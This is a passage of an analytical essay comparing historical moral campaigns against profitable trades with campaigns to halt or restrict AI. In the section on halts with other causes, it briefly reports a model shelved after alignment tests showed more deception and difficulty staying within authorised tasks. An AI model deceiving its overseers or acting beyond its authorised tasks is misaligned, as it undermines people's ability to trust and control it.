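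The moratorium formally ended in 2004, but little changed. The United States, Canada and Argentina won a World Trade Organization case against the EU in 2006. The EU approved a GM potato in 2010, but its General Court annulled the approval in 2013. By the late 2010s farmers could legally grow only one GM crop in the EU, an insect-resistant maize, which Spanish farmers planted on roughly 100,000 hectares. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to relax the rules for many plants made with newer gene-editing methods, but kept the older rules for other GM crops.

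GM farming kept growing outside Europe. Farmers planted 39.9 million hectares of GM crops in 1999 and 185.1 million in 2016. Five countries (the United States, Brazil, Argentina, Canada and India) had 91 per cent of the 2016 total. Europe imports large quantities of GM soya to feed its livestock, much as Britain imported slave-grown sugar after 1846.

Europe's refusal discouraged planting in some other places. Mohorčich describes how poorer food-exporting countries feared losing European customers if buyers considered their harvests contaminated. In this case, a ban in one large market partly spread to its suppliers, which is the opposite of displacement.

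A business may fail to arrive even when the campaign against it loses, as happened with genetically modified (GM) crops in New Zealand. O'Brien's *If You Plant It, They Will Come* compares protest there and in Britain. British protest peaked in 1999 and faded as the government backed away from commercial planting. Campaigners in New Zealand failed to make a temporary moratorium permanent, and their protests collapsed. The moratorium ended in 2003, which a count of laws won and lost would record as a defeat, but the country's farmers grew no GM crops commercially for at least two decades afterwards.

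Europe gave up little by refusing GM crops, because they cut farmers' costs only slightly and shoppers noticed no benefit. In the United States, too, campaigners did best with food that people eat directly. Potato growers dropped a GM variety after restaurant chains worried about protests over their chips, but American farmers kept planting GM maize and soya for animal feed and processed food. The case also shows that a campaign can win on weak evidence, since the main scientific academies have found approved GM foods no riskier to eat than others.

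### Alcohol in the United States

Prohibition was a much larger sacrifice. Brewing was one of America's biggest industries before the First World War, and taxes on drink supplied nearly a third of federal revenue in 1910. The Anti-Saloon League, founded in the 1890s with strong support from Protestant churches, judged candidates only on whether they would vote against drink. It backed both Republicans and Democrats, including some who drank. Its voters could decide close elections, which is the kind of leverage Kaufmann and Pape think British abolitionists had.

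The League also had luck. The income tax, which became constitutional in 1913, gave the government another source of money. The war with Germany made it easy to attack brewers, many of whom had German names. In December 1917 the House of Representatives approved a constitutional amendment by 282 votes to 128, and enough states had ratified it by January 1919. Owners had one year to close or convert their businesses and received no compensation. The Supreme Court had set a precedent in 1887, when it upheld a Kansas ban despite a challenge from Peter Mugler, a brewer whose premises lost three-quarters of their value.

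The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991, from deaths and arrests linked to alcohol, that drinking fell at first to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to between 60 and 70 per cent. Canadian distillers supplied smugglers, and criminal gangs took over much of the trade at home. After 1929 the Depression cut income-tax receipts, which made a legal, taxable drinks industry attractive. The states ratified repeal in December 1933.

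Prohibition is the best evidence that winning a moral majority is not enough to stop a lucrative business. The campaign secured a constitutional amendment, which is harder to pass than anything the British abolitionists needed, but the country repealed it less than fifteen years after ratification. Millions of Americans still wanted alcohol and could buy it nearby. Britain's 1807 ban on the slave trade was easier to enforce because the government had to watch ships and ports rather than its citizens' homes. Few people in Britain wanted to buy captives, and the ban still let them buy sugar.

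### Opium from India

The campaign against the opium trade is closer to British abolition. In the nineteenth century the British government in India ran a monopoly on opium production in Bengal and taxed opium from western India. Merchants shipped most of the drug to China. Quakers helped found a society against the trade in London in 1874, and in 1891 the House of Commons called the trade "morally indefensible". The government appointed a commission, which in 1895 recommended leaving the trade alone.

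The Commons condemned the trade again in May 1906, this time without a vote, after the Liberals had won a large majority. China announced that it would end opium smoking within ten years. Under an agreement that took effect in 1908, India cut its exports of about 51,000 chests by 5,100 chests a year, provided that China cut its poppy growing at the same pace. India stopped selling opium for the Chinese market in 1913, ahead of schedule.

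Like Jamaican sugar, India's opium trade with China was still profitable but in decline when campaigners defeated it. Opium brought in about a seventh of the Indian government's revenue around 1880 but well under a tenth by 1906. Its share fell because of competition from Chinese farmers, who by 1906 grew roughly ten times as much opium as China imported. Prices also rose steeply as exports fell, which offset some of the lost revenue.

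The cost fell mainly on India's treasury, so British voters could oppose the trade on moral grounds at little expense to themselves. Indians had no say in electing the Parliament that condemned it.

China had nearly suppressed poppy growing by 1917, but it then broke up into territories ruled by rival generals, who taxed opium to pay their armies. Chinese farmers were soon producing it in enormous quantities again. India kept exporting opium to other parts of Asia until the mid-1930s. The campaign permanently ended Britain's part in supplying China, but it reduced opium smoking there for little more than a few years.

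### Fossil fuels and the ten trillion dollars

*The New Abolitionism*, a 2014 article in The Nation by the American journalist Chris Hayes, compares climate campaigners with abolitionists. Enslaved people made up about 16 per cent of all household wealth in the United States in 1860, worth $10 trillion in modern terms by Hayes's estimate. He reported that the world could release about 565 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide by the middle of the century and still keep global warming below 2°C. Companies and governments owned fossil fuel reserves that would release 2,795 billion tonnes, so they would have to leave four-fifths in the ground. One analyst valued that four-fifths at $20 trillion, which Hayes halved to $10 trillion to allow for error. He concluded that the only precedent for giving up so much wealth was emancipation in 1865, after a war.

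Hayes's parallel between slaveholding and burning coal was about money and politics, and he ruled out any moral comparison. As cotton made slavery more valuable, Southern politicians had gone from excusing it to praising it. He saw the same change among Republicans, some of whom had supported action on climate change before the boom in American oil and gas.

The comparison has three weaknesses. The first is that Hayes measured slavery as a share of one country's wealth, but fossil fuels are owned around the world. Global household wealth in 2014 was about $260 trillion, so $10 trillion to $20 trillion was about 4 to 8 per cent of it. As a share of wealth, climate campaigners were asking for a quarter to a half of what American slaveholders lost.

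Emancipation also did not destroy what the slaveholders had owned. Freed people could still work, though their labour now belonged to them, and within twenty years the South was growing as much cotton as before the war. Coal left in the ground is of no use to anyone, so its owners lose, and so do customers who have no other source of energy. This makes the climate campaign harder than Hayes's figures suggest.

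Finally, no single legislature can end oil production. Parliament could free everyone enslaved in the British colonies, but most of the world's oil reserves belong to governments such as Saudi Arabia's.

Hayes was still hopeful because he thought the industry had a weakness that slaveholders did not. Oil companies need a constant supply of new capital, and were spending $1.8 billion a day looking for more reserves. Campaigners could cut off the money by blocking projects such as the Keystone XL pipeline from Canada and persuading universities and pension funds to sell their shares.

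Campaigners went on to win many of the fights that Hayes described. President Obama refused Keystone XL a permit in 2015, and after President Trump revived the project, President Biden cancelled it in 2021. More than 1,600 institutions have promised to sell at least some of their fossil fuel investments. Together they manage about $40 trillion, but that figure covers all their assets, not just the shares they sold.

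Fossil fuel production rose despite the campaign against it. Between 2014 and 2024, world oil production grew from about 89 million to 97 million barrels a day, gas production grew by about a fifth, and coal production reached a record of more than 9 billion tonnes a year. Producers in Alberta, whose oil the Keystone XL pipeline would have carried, increased their output and used other routes. The International Energy Agency estimated that the oil and gas industry earned about $4 trillion in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised prices, compared with an average of $1.5 trillion in the years before.

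Investors did become less willing to pay for new wells, mainly because the oil price collapsed after 2014. One of Hayes's sources had said that companies would have no viable business if shareholders demanded dividends instead of exploration. Many shareholders did demand dividends, and companies paid them record sums while drilling more productive wells.

Coal power has declined where other energy sources could replace it. Coal generated about 30 per cent of Britain's electricity in 2014, and the last coal-fired power station closed in September 2024. Campaigners helped win the climate laws behind this decline, but a carbon tax, gas and cheaper wind power made the change affordable.

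Twelve years is too short a time to call the climate campaign a failure. In 1799, twelve years after the London abolition committee first met, British ships were still carrying about 40,000 captives a year. But events since 2014 are evidence against the idea that campaigners can cut off funding to a profitable industry while customers still depend on it.

### A comparison of social movements

The Sentience Institute, which also published Anthis and Anthis's study of British antislavery, has tried to compare movements more systematically. In *Key Lessons From Social Movement History*, Harris (2021) drew on studies of campaigns against slavery, the death penalty and abortion, and for children's rights, prisoners' rights and Fair Trade, among others. He scored each movement on up to 43 measures, such as how much it changed the law and which tactics it used, and looked for correlations among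 the measures.

Several of his findings fit the cases above. Companies give way more easily when a product makes up a small part of their profits. Campaigners tend to win their first laws in places that hardly use the practice, as with slavery in the northern United States. Laws can also change before behaviour does. Movements tended to succeed more when they spent more on educating the public, and less when they relied heavily on pressuring companies.

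Harris also found weak evidence that heavy public attention makes new laws harder to pass. GM crops are a counterexample, since opposition in Europe grew with the amount of press coverage, and politicians followed. Attention may help campaigners when the public is already uneasy and hurt them when their demands are unpopular.

This evidence can suggest ideas but cannot settle much. Harris assigned the scores himself, covered only a few movements, and left out some strong correlations he thought misleading. With 43 measures there are 903 possible pairs, and if none were related, about 45 would still pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance. Harris did not test every pair, and he says the statistics were only one aid to his thinking. His sample also has the bias that Geddes describes, because researchers chose movements that were already well known and seemed useful to animal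 advocates.

The finding about small products has the most support because it has a clear mechanism and appears in several campaigns. In 2011, for example, Hospira, an American drug company, stopped making an anaesthetic that prisons used in executions. It was a minor product, and defending it would have cost Hospira more than the drug earned.

### How far to lower the odds

Three of the four campaigns persuaded governments to stop a profitable business, so winning a ban is less rare than Kaufmann and Pape's single case suggests. Kaufmann and Pape were looking for something much rarer, a country that knowingly accepts a large loss and keeps accepting it. Europe lost little by refusing GM crops, and India paid most of the cost of ending the opium trade. Americans accepted a large loss when they banned alcohol, but they later repealed the ban.

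A reasonable guess is that a large, well-organised moral campaign has about a one in three chance of closing a lucrative trade when the trade matters little to the country that bans it, or when outsiders bear most of the loss, and about a one in ten chance when the trade is central to the country's economy. Both estimates are judgements from a handful of famous cases, and counting forgotten defeats would probably lower them. Someone who knew only the British story might put the chance at one in two. The chance that a ban in one country also shrinks the business worldwide is lower than either estimate. British abolition did better than most bans in this respect, since rivals probably replaced only part of the trade that Britain gave up.

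The time a campaign takes also matters. Campaigners needed 20 years to end the British slave trade, 39 to end Indian opium sales to China and 46 to free the enslaved in the British colonies. Europe turned against GM crops in about three years, when hardly any of its farmers had started growing them and almost nobody there stood to lose income.

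## What has public pressure stopped in AI so far?

Most of the AI that campaigners have stopped so far earned its makers little. No campaign has yet forced a company to withdraw a frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems of its time) or to stop training the next one. Europe refused GM crops before its farmers depended on them, but campaigners against AI are starting later, when more than a billion people already use it.

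| Episode | What stopped | How long it lasted | Who filled the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | Google's work on drone footage for the Pentagon | Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025 | Palantir |
| Facial recognition for police, 2020 | Sales by IBM, Amazon and Microsoft | Amazon made its halt open-ended in 2021 | Specialist firms |
| Character.AI and children, 2025 | Open-ended chat for under-18s | Still in place, but the company is bankrupt | Other chatbots |
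| Sexualised images from Grok, 2026 | Some images, in some countries | Images were still appearing in June | Smaller "nudify" apps |
| EU AI Act, 2025 and 2026 | Eight uses, then sexual deepfakes | In force | Nobody who can lawfully sell in the EU |
| Schools in New York and Los Angeles, 2026 | Pupils' use of generative AI | Since September | Probably pupils' own accounts at home |
| Local refusals of data centres | Individual building projects | Some collapsed within weeks | Other sites |

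### Google and the Pentagon

In 2018 Google was helping the US Defense Department use AI to analyse drone footage, in a program called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. According to internal emails that Gizmodo reported at the time, the contract was worth $15 million, and executives hoped it would grow to as much as $250 million a year. The program continued with little disruption after Palantir, an American data-analysis company, took over the work, and Tom's Hardware now describes it as a $13 billion program.

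Google returned to military work before it changed its principles. According to The Next Web, it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022 and removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025, citing global competition in AI. In 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

Employees protested again, but this time the deal went ahead. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported that close to 600 people signed an open letter before the deal and that the number later reached about a thousand. Google's parent company grew from about 85,000 employees in 2018 to about 190,000 now, so the share who signed fell from roughly one in twenty to one in two hundred.

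Nolan's sources gave several reasons for the weaker protest. Layoffs have made tech workers more afraid for their jobs. After Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Some staff did not know about the deal because Google had not announced it to them. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms.

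The contract states that Google's technology should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. The Decoder reports that Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request, while OpenAI said it had kept full control of its safeguards.

Customers had more effect on OpenAI than employees had on Google. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had refused the "any lawful purpose" wording. When OpenAI accepted it in a deal with the military, users boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The boycott may have improved the terms, but the military kept access to OpenAI's product.

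Google did leave one smaller contract, a $100 million Pentagon program for drone swarms, officially because it lacked the resources. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg saw internal records showing that an ethics review came before the withdrawal. Google kept the far broader classified deal.

### Facial recognition and the police

Facial recognition software compares a photograph of a face with a database of others. Civil rights activists had long warned that it makes more mistakes with darker-skinned people. The Associated Press reported that Amazon's workers were among those pressing the company to stop selling the software to police.

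In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three companies gave in to public pressure over facial recognition within a week. IBM left the business. Amazon then barred police from using its software for a year, hoping to give Congress time to pass rules (Fortune, 2020). Microsoft barred police from using its software a day later, according to *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (Vanian, 2020).

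The companies gave up very little money. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of Amazon's best-known police customers, was paying about $7 a month for its searches.

Amazon has kept its halt on police use of its facial recognition software longer than it promised. Congress passed no rules on the technology, and in May 2021 the company extended the halt until further notice (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021). Police forces used other suppliers. Detroit police had spent about $1.8 million since 2017 on a system from a specialist firm and used it in 117 investigations in 2020, according to Biometric Update. Clearview AI, which built its database by copying photographs from the internet, told the BBC in 2023 that American police had searched it nearly a million times.

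Local governments have since stopped some uses that the companies could not. San Francisco barred its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, and other cities copied it. These laws can be short-lived. Virginia effectively banned local police from using the technology in 2021 but let them use it again a year later.

The campaign is still winning in new places, however. Milwaukee's police no longer use facial recognition, although cases involving past use are still in the courts (Blake, 2026, *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers*). Erie County in New York, which includes Buffalo, banned businesses from using it in May 2026. *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition* (Maung, 2026) links that vote to a disclosure by Wegmans, a supermarket chain. In September, six years after Amazon asked for federal rules, lawmakers in Congress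 revived a bill (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*) that would stop federal agencies from using biometric surveillance unless Congress explicitly authorised it.

### Character.AI and children

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. Several families sued it, including that of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide minutes after using one of its chatbots. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was also investigating it and six other companies. In October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Children could still make videos and stories with the characters.

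Losing its users under 18 probably cost Character.AI little. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reported that they made up about 10 per cent of its 20 million monthly users, and that the company expected its revenue to reach a rate of $50 million a year. If minors brought in a tenth of that, the ban cost about $400,000 a month. The company was spending $10 million a month on computing in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which takes its figures from 404 Media's reporting on the bankruptcy papers.

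Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company also told the court its business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. In August it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The business was already failing, and the lawsuits hastened its collapse.

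Forty state attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that Character.AI had adopted its limits on children voluntarily and that a new owner could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). In late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of users' chats. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors (Constantin, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, 2026).

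A week later the company announced a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had bid more than $32 million. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that no under-18 accounts will go to the buyer. The attorneys general are probably responsible for that exclusion. The two bids total about a twentieth of the $1 billion at which investors valued the company in 2023. If the court approves the sale at its December hearing, adults will keep using the service.

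### Grok's images and the European bans

In January 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. Musk's AI company, xAI, first limited the tool to paying subscribers. Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* reports that the British prime minister called this "not a solution" because it turned the abuse into a paid feature.

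Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on a Saturday and Malaysia did the same on the Sunday. On the Monday, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation. Fortune (2026) found that Grok was still producing thousands of sexual deepfakes after xAI's first restrictions. Later that week, xAI said it would block images of people in skimpy clothing "in jurisdictions where it's illegal", but it did not name the jurisdictions, according to The Star's *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026).

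The European Commission opened its own investigation, which RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026) describes as separate from Ofcom's. Neither investigation produced a quick result. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that the images were still on the platform, and Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its investigation in October.

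The scandal did help change EU law. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, had banned eight practices since February 2025, including scoring citizens on their social behaviour, copying faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and reading employees' emotions at work. Digital-rights groups had campaigned hardest against facial recognition in public places, but governments kept exceptions that let police use it in cases of serious crime. Most of the banned practices were rare in Europe or earned little money there, so the bans did not cost the industry much.

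On 2 December 2026 an EU ban also took effect on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, with leading the push for the ban. Parliament approved it in the same vote as measures to simplify companies' other duties under the AI Act (European Parliament 2026, *AI Act*).

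This is the firmest legal ban that public anger at AI has produced, and it took less than a year. It covers a use that almost nobody defends in public, and a company can comply by blocking certain images and still sell the rest of its product.

### Classrooms and building sites

The two largest school districts in the United States restricted generative AI in September 2026. New York City banned it for pupils in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles declared a moratorium for all its pupils, Education Week reported. AI companies lose some classroom customers, and perhaps some future ones, but pupils can still use chatbots at home. New York had also blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023, but it dropped that policy four months later.

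Opponents of data centres have disrupted far more investment. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, of which about $18 billion was blocked and the rest delayed. Residents usually complain about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland, and seldom about what the computers will do.

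Local votes against data centres often fail to stop them. In 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted against rezoning farmland for a data centre that OpenAI and Oracle planned to use. The developer and the landowners sued, and the township settled. Construction began weeks after the vote, according to the headline of Sharon Goldman's 2026 article in Fortune. In Tucson, Arizona, the city council unanimously refused to annex land for a data centre, and the developer pursued the project outside the city limits.

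### The campaign against superintelligence

Other campaigners want to stop the most advanced AI before anyone builds it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 100,000 people have since signed. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, urged Britain to lead negotiations for an international agreement. A 2026 declaration by Stop the Race to Replace repeats the statement's demand in almost the same words.

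The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its forecast *AI 2027*, wants a delay instead. Axios' *First look* describes the group's plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would put off superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that it was worth recommending "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". No government has adopted either demand.

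Some of the pressure now comes from inside the companies. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not call for a slowdown, but in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. Amodei's November proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next, but he opposes a general pause.

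Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and the Center for AI Safety reported a surge of public attention afterwards. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left soon after and called the company's culture "broken". On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. They disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported. None of this stopped a product. The employees of 2026 were objecting to the business itself, whereas Google's employees in 2018 had objected to one contract, which the company could drop without changing the rest of its business.

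On 12 November, the American consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to stop further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the dangers of their own technology. No one has made a more sweeping demand of a court about AI, but the case has barely begun.

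Congress has considered several bills and passed none of them. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared the three main proposals in December:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up a regulator but no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

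All three would let the government block dangerous models.

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, agreeing to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord does not require the companies to stop any of their work.

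### What the polls ask, and whether AI decides votes

Most Americans favour slowing AI down, but the size of the majority depends on how the question is worded. In April 2023 YouGov told people about an open letter from technology leaders and asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", and 69 per cent said they would. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, worded its question differently that spring and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against.

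In 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. A poll for the Future of Life Institute the same year found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. The institute was campaigning for that position, so Gallup's result is better evidence, although Gallup asked about rules rather than a halt.

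People can hold these opinions without voting on them. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, argues in *Overton window shift amnesia* that this is changing, and that Americans now rank the danger of AI above abortion and guns. Elmore is an advocate, and a ranking in a survey does not show that anyone changed their vote. A voter may worry a great deal about AI but see no difference between the two candidates on the ballot.

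The best evidence that AI can affect how people vote comes from a dispute over electricity bills. In November 2025 Georgia's voters removed two Republican members of the state commission that regulates power companies, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres' demand for electricity was a major issue. Nothing comparable has happened in Congress. British abolitionists won pledges from candidates before an election, whereas campaigners against AI have persuaded sitting politicians to sign statements. More than 100 members of the British Parliament, for example, have backed binding rules on the most powerful systems. But a politician gives up little by signing if voters do not punish those who refuse.

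### Halts that had other causes

The most valuable AI products to be halted, even briefly, were halted for reasons other than public pressure. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters, The Wall Street Journal had reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Two months later it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with extra safeguards.

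Public pressure may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, since the decision came in the same month that Coxon's resignation drew attention to the risks. Companies also write their own safety standards with regulators and the public in mind. But no campaign had called for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in particular, and the public did not know about its test results until after the decision.

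Governments have stopped some uses on security grounds. Elmore describes a "partial pause" in June, when the White House used export controls to shut off almost all access to Claude Fable. The pause did not last, since Anthropic was selling a newer version by November. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months, because the company had refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic is challenging the label in court.

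Of the three kinds of halt, public pressure has clearly achieved only limits on uses. A few of these are legal bans, such as the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes, but they cover narrow uses and leave the underlying models on sale. Campaigners have delayed data centres, sometimes long enough that the project was cancelled, but they have not yet delayed the release of a frontier model. Companies have delayed releases on their own, by weeks or months.

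## Which conditions of abolition does AI meet?

In April 1791, four years after the London committee first met, the Commons rejected Wilberforce's motion against the slave trade by almost two to one. The campaign to halt advanced AI is now about as old as the abolition campaign was then, if it began with the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Its failure to stop a frontier model so far is therefore weak evidence about its chances. A better test is whether it has the advantages that helped the abolitionists.

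| Condition | British abolition | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most people already concede the wrong | Yes, before the campaign began | For some uses, but not for AI itself |
| Visible victims | Captives, and former slaves who testified | For present harms only |
| Influential supporters with no money in the business | Industrialists and Dissenters | Some, but many prominent critics own a stake |
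| Close political balance | Yes in 1807, less so in 1833 | Yes, but few people vote on AI |
| Narrow first target | The slave trade | Training of larger models |
| Owners the state can buy out | £20 million in 1833 | Affordable for two firms, probably not for the industry |
| Power to enforce the rule on rivals | Partial, and slow | Possible through chips, if China agrees |
| Enough time | 46 years | Doubtful |

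### How much money is at stake

Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026, when it applied to sell shares. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) traces most of the official loss of $80 billion to a change in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares, which cost the company no cash. Excluding that change and some other items, including the shares it gives its staff, Anthropic earned $1.62 billion.

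OpenAI is further from making a profit. It took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Its quarterly revenue had reached $10 billion by the third quarter of 2026, but its losses had widened, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

Investors nevertheless valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its IPO price, according to *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (Scripps News, 2026). The table compares these sums with the value of the slaveholders' property, assuming American national income of about $32 trillion in 2026.

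| What | Amount | Share of one year's national income |
|---|---|---|
| Enslaved people in the United States, 1860 | $3.1–3.6 billion | 75–90% |
| Enslaved people in the British colonies, 1833 | £45 million | About 13% |
| British compensation to owners, 1833 | £20 million | About 5% |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, November 2026 | $2.75 trillion | About 9% |
| Yearly sales of both, at mid-2026 rates | $86 billion | About 0.3% |
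| Capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026, mostly on data centres | $650 billion | About 2% |

Relative to the size of the economy, the two companies are worth less than the value placed on the people whom Parliament freed in 1833, and about a tenth of the value placed on the people enslaved in the United States in 1860. But many other companies would also lose from a halt. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, passed $5 trillion in market value in October 2025, and including it raises the total from 9 per cent of the economy to about a quarter. A full count would be higher still, though nobody can say how much of Google's or Microsoft's value depends on AI.

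Most of this value rests on profits that investors expect later. The two companies are priced at about 32 times their current annual sales, before any costs. In the late 1850s an American planter paid about eight and a half times the annual rent for an enslaved worker, and that rent was what remained after the worker's keep. Anthropic's value also rose by half a trillion dollars in a morning, when its shares opened at $111.50 against an offer price of $83 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The next day they fell 6 per cent before trading opened (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*).

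A credible threat of law can lower such prices long before any law passes. If investors saw a one-in-five chance of a law that would halve future profits, they would pay 10 per cent less. For these two companies that is $275 billion, or three years' sales. On 14 September, after the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown, Nvidia's shares fell 3.3 per cent and those of the memory makers Micron and Sandisk fell about 5 per cent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The shares fell although no government had adopted the idea, but the modest size of the fall suggests that investors thought strict limits unlikely.

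Lower prices would hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic, because OpenAI spends more than it earns and needs investors to cover the difference. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share sale, which raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But it has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing capacity and must pay for 70 per cent of it, or $441 billion, even if it doesn't use it. That is more than twice its cash, including the proceeds of the sale. A company with fixed debts, like a planter with a mortgage, has strong reasons to fight a law that would stop it growing.

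### The argument that nobody can stop it

Some people conclude from sums like these that someone will build superintelligence whatever campaigners do. The programmer Fernando Borretti argues in *On Inevitability* (2026) that they confuse what may happen eventually with what has to happen now, just as being sure to die one day is no reason to die today. He suggests that anyone who calls superintelligence inevitable should say within how many years they expect it.

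Borretti's main evidence is how few people are involved. He counts two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, spending hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. A small group of researchers moves between the leading companies, bringing the same methods with them. He also argues that AI's economic value does not guarantee that it will continue, since rich countries have given up other valuable technologies, especially nuclear power.

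He overstates both points. Google competes with the two companies he means, and several others are not far behind. Nuclear power still supplies about 9 per cent of the world's electricity, and China is building reactors quickly. As with GM crops, some countries rejected a useful technology while others went ahead with it. But his distinction between "eventually" and "now" is sound, and it matters for a campaign that wants delay. Defenders of the slave trade also called a ban pointless, but rivals probably replaced only part of the trade that Britain gave up.

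### A wrong that people already concede

Many Britons thought slavery wrong before 1787, so the first campaigners had to turn that opinion into action. People agree mainly that particular uses of AI are wrong. Almost nobody defends sexual deepfakes of real women or chatbots that harm children, and companies and governments have acted fastest against these uses. There is no similar agreement that building or selling AI is wrong, and more than a billion people use it.

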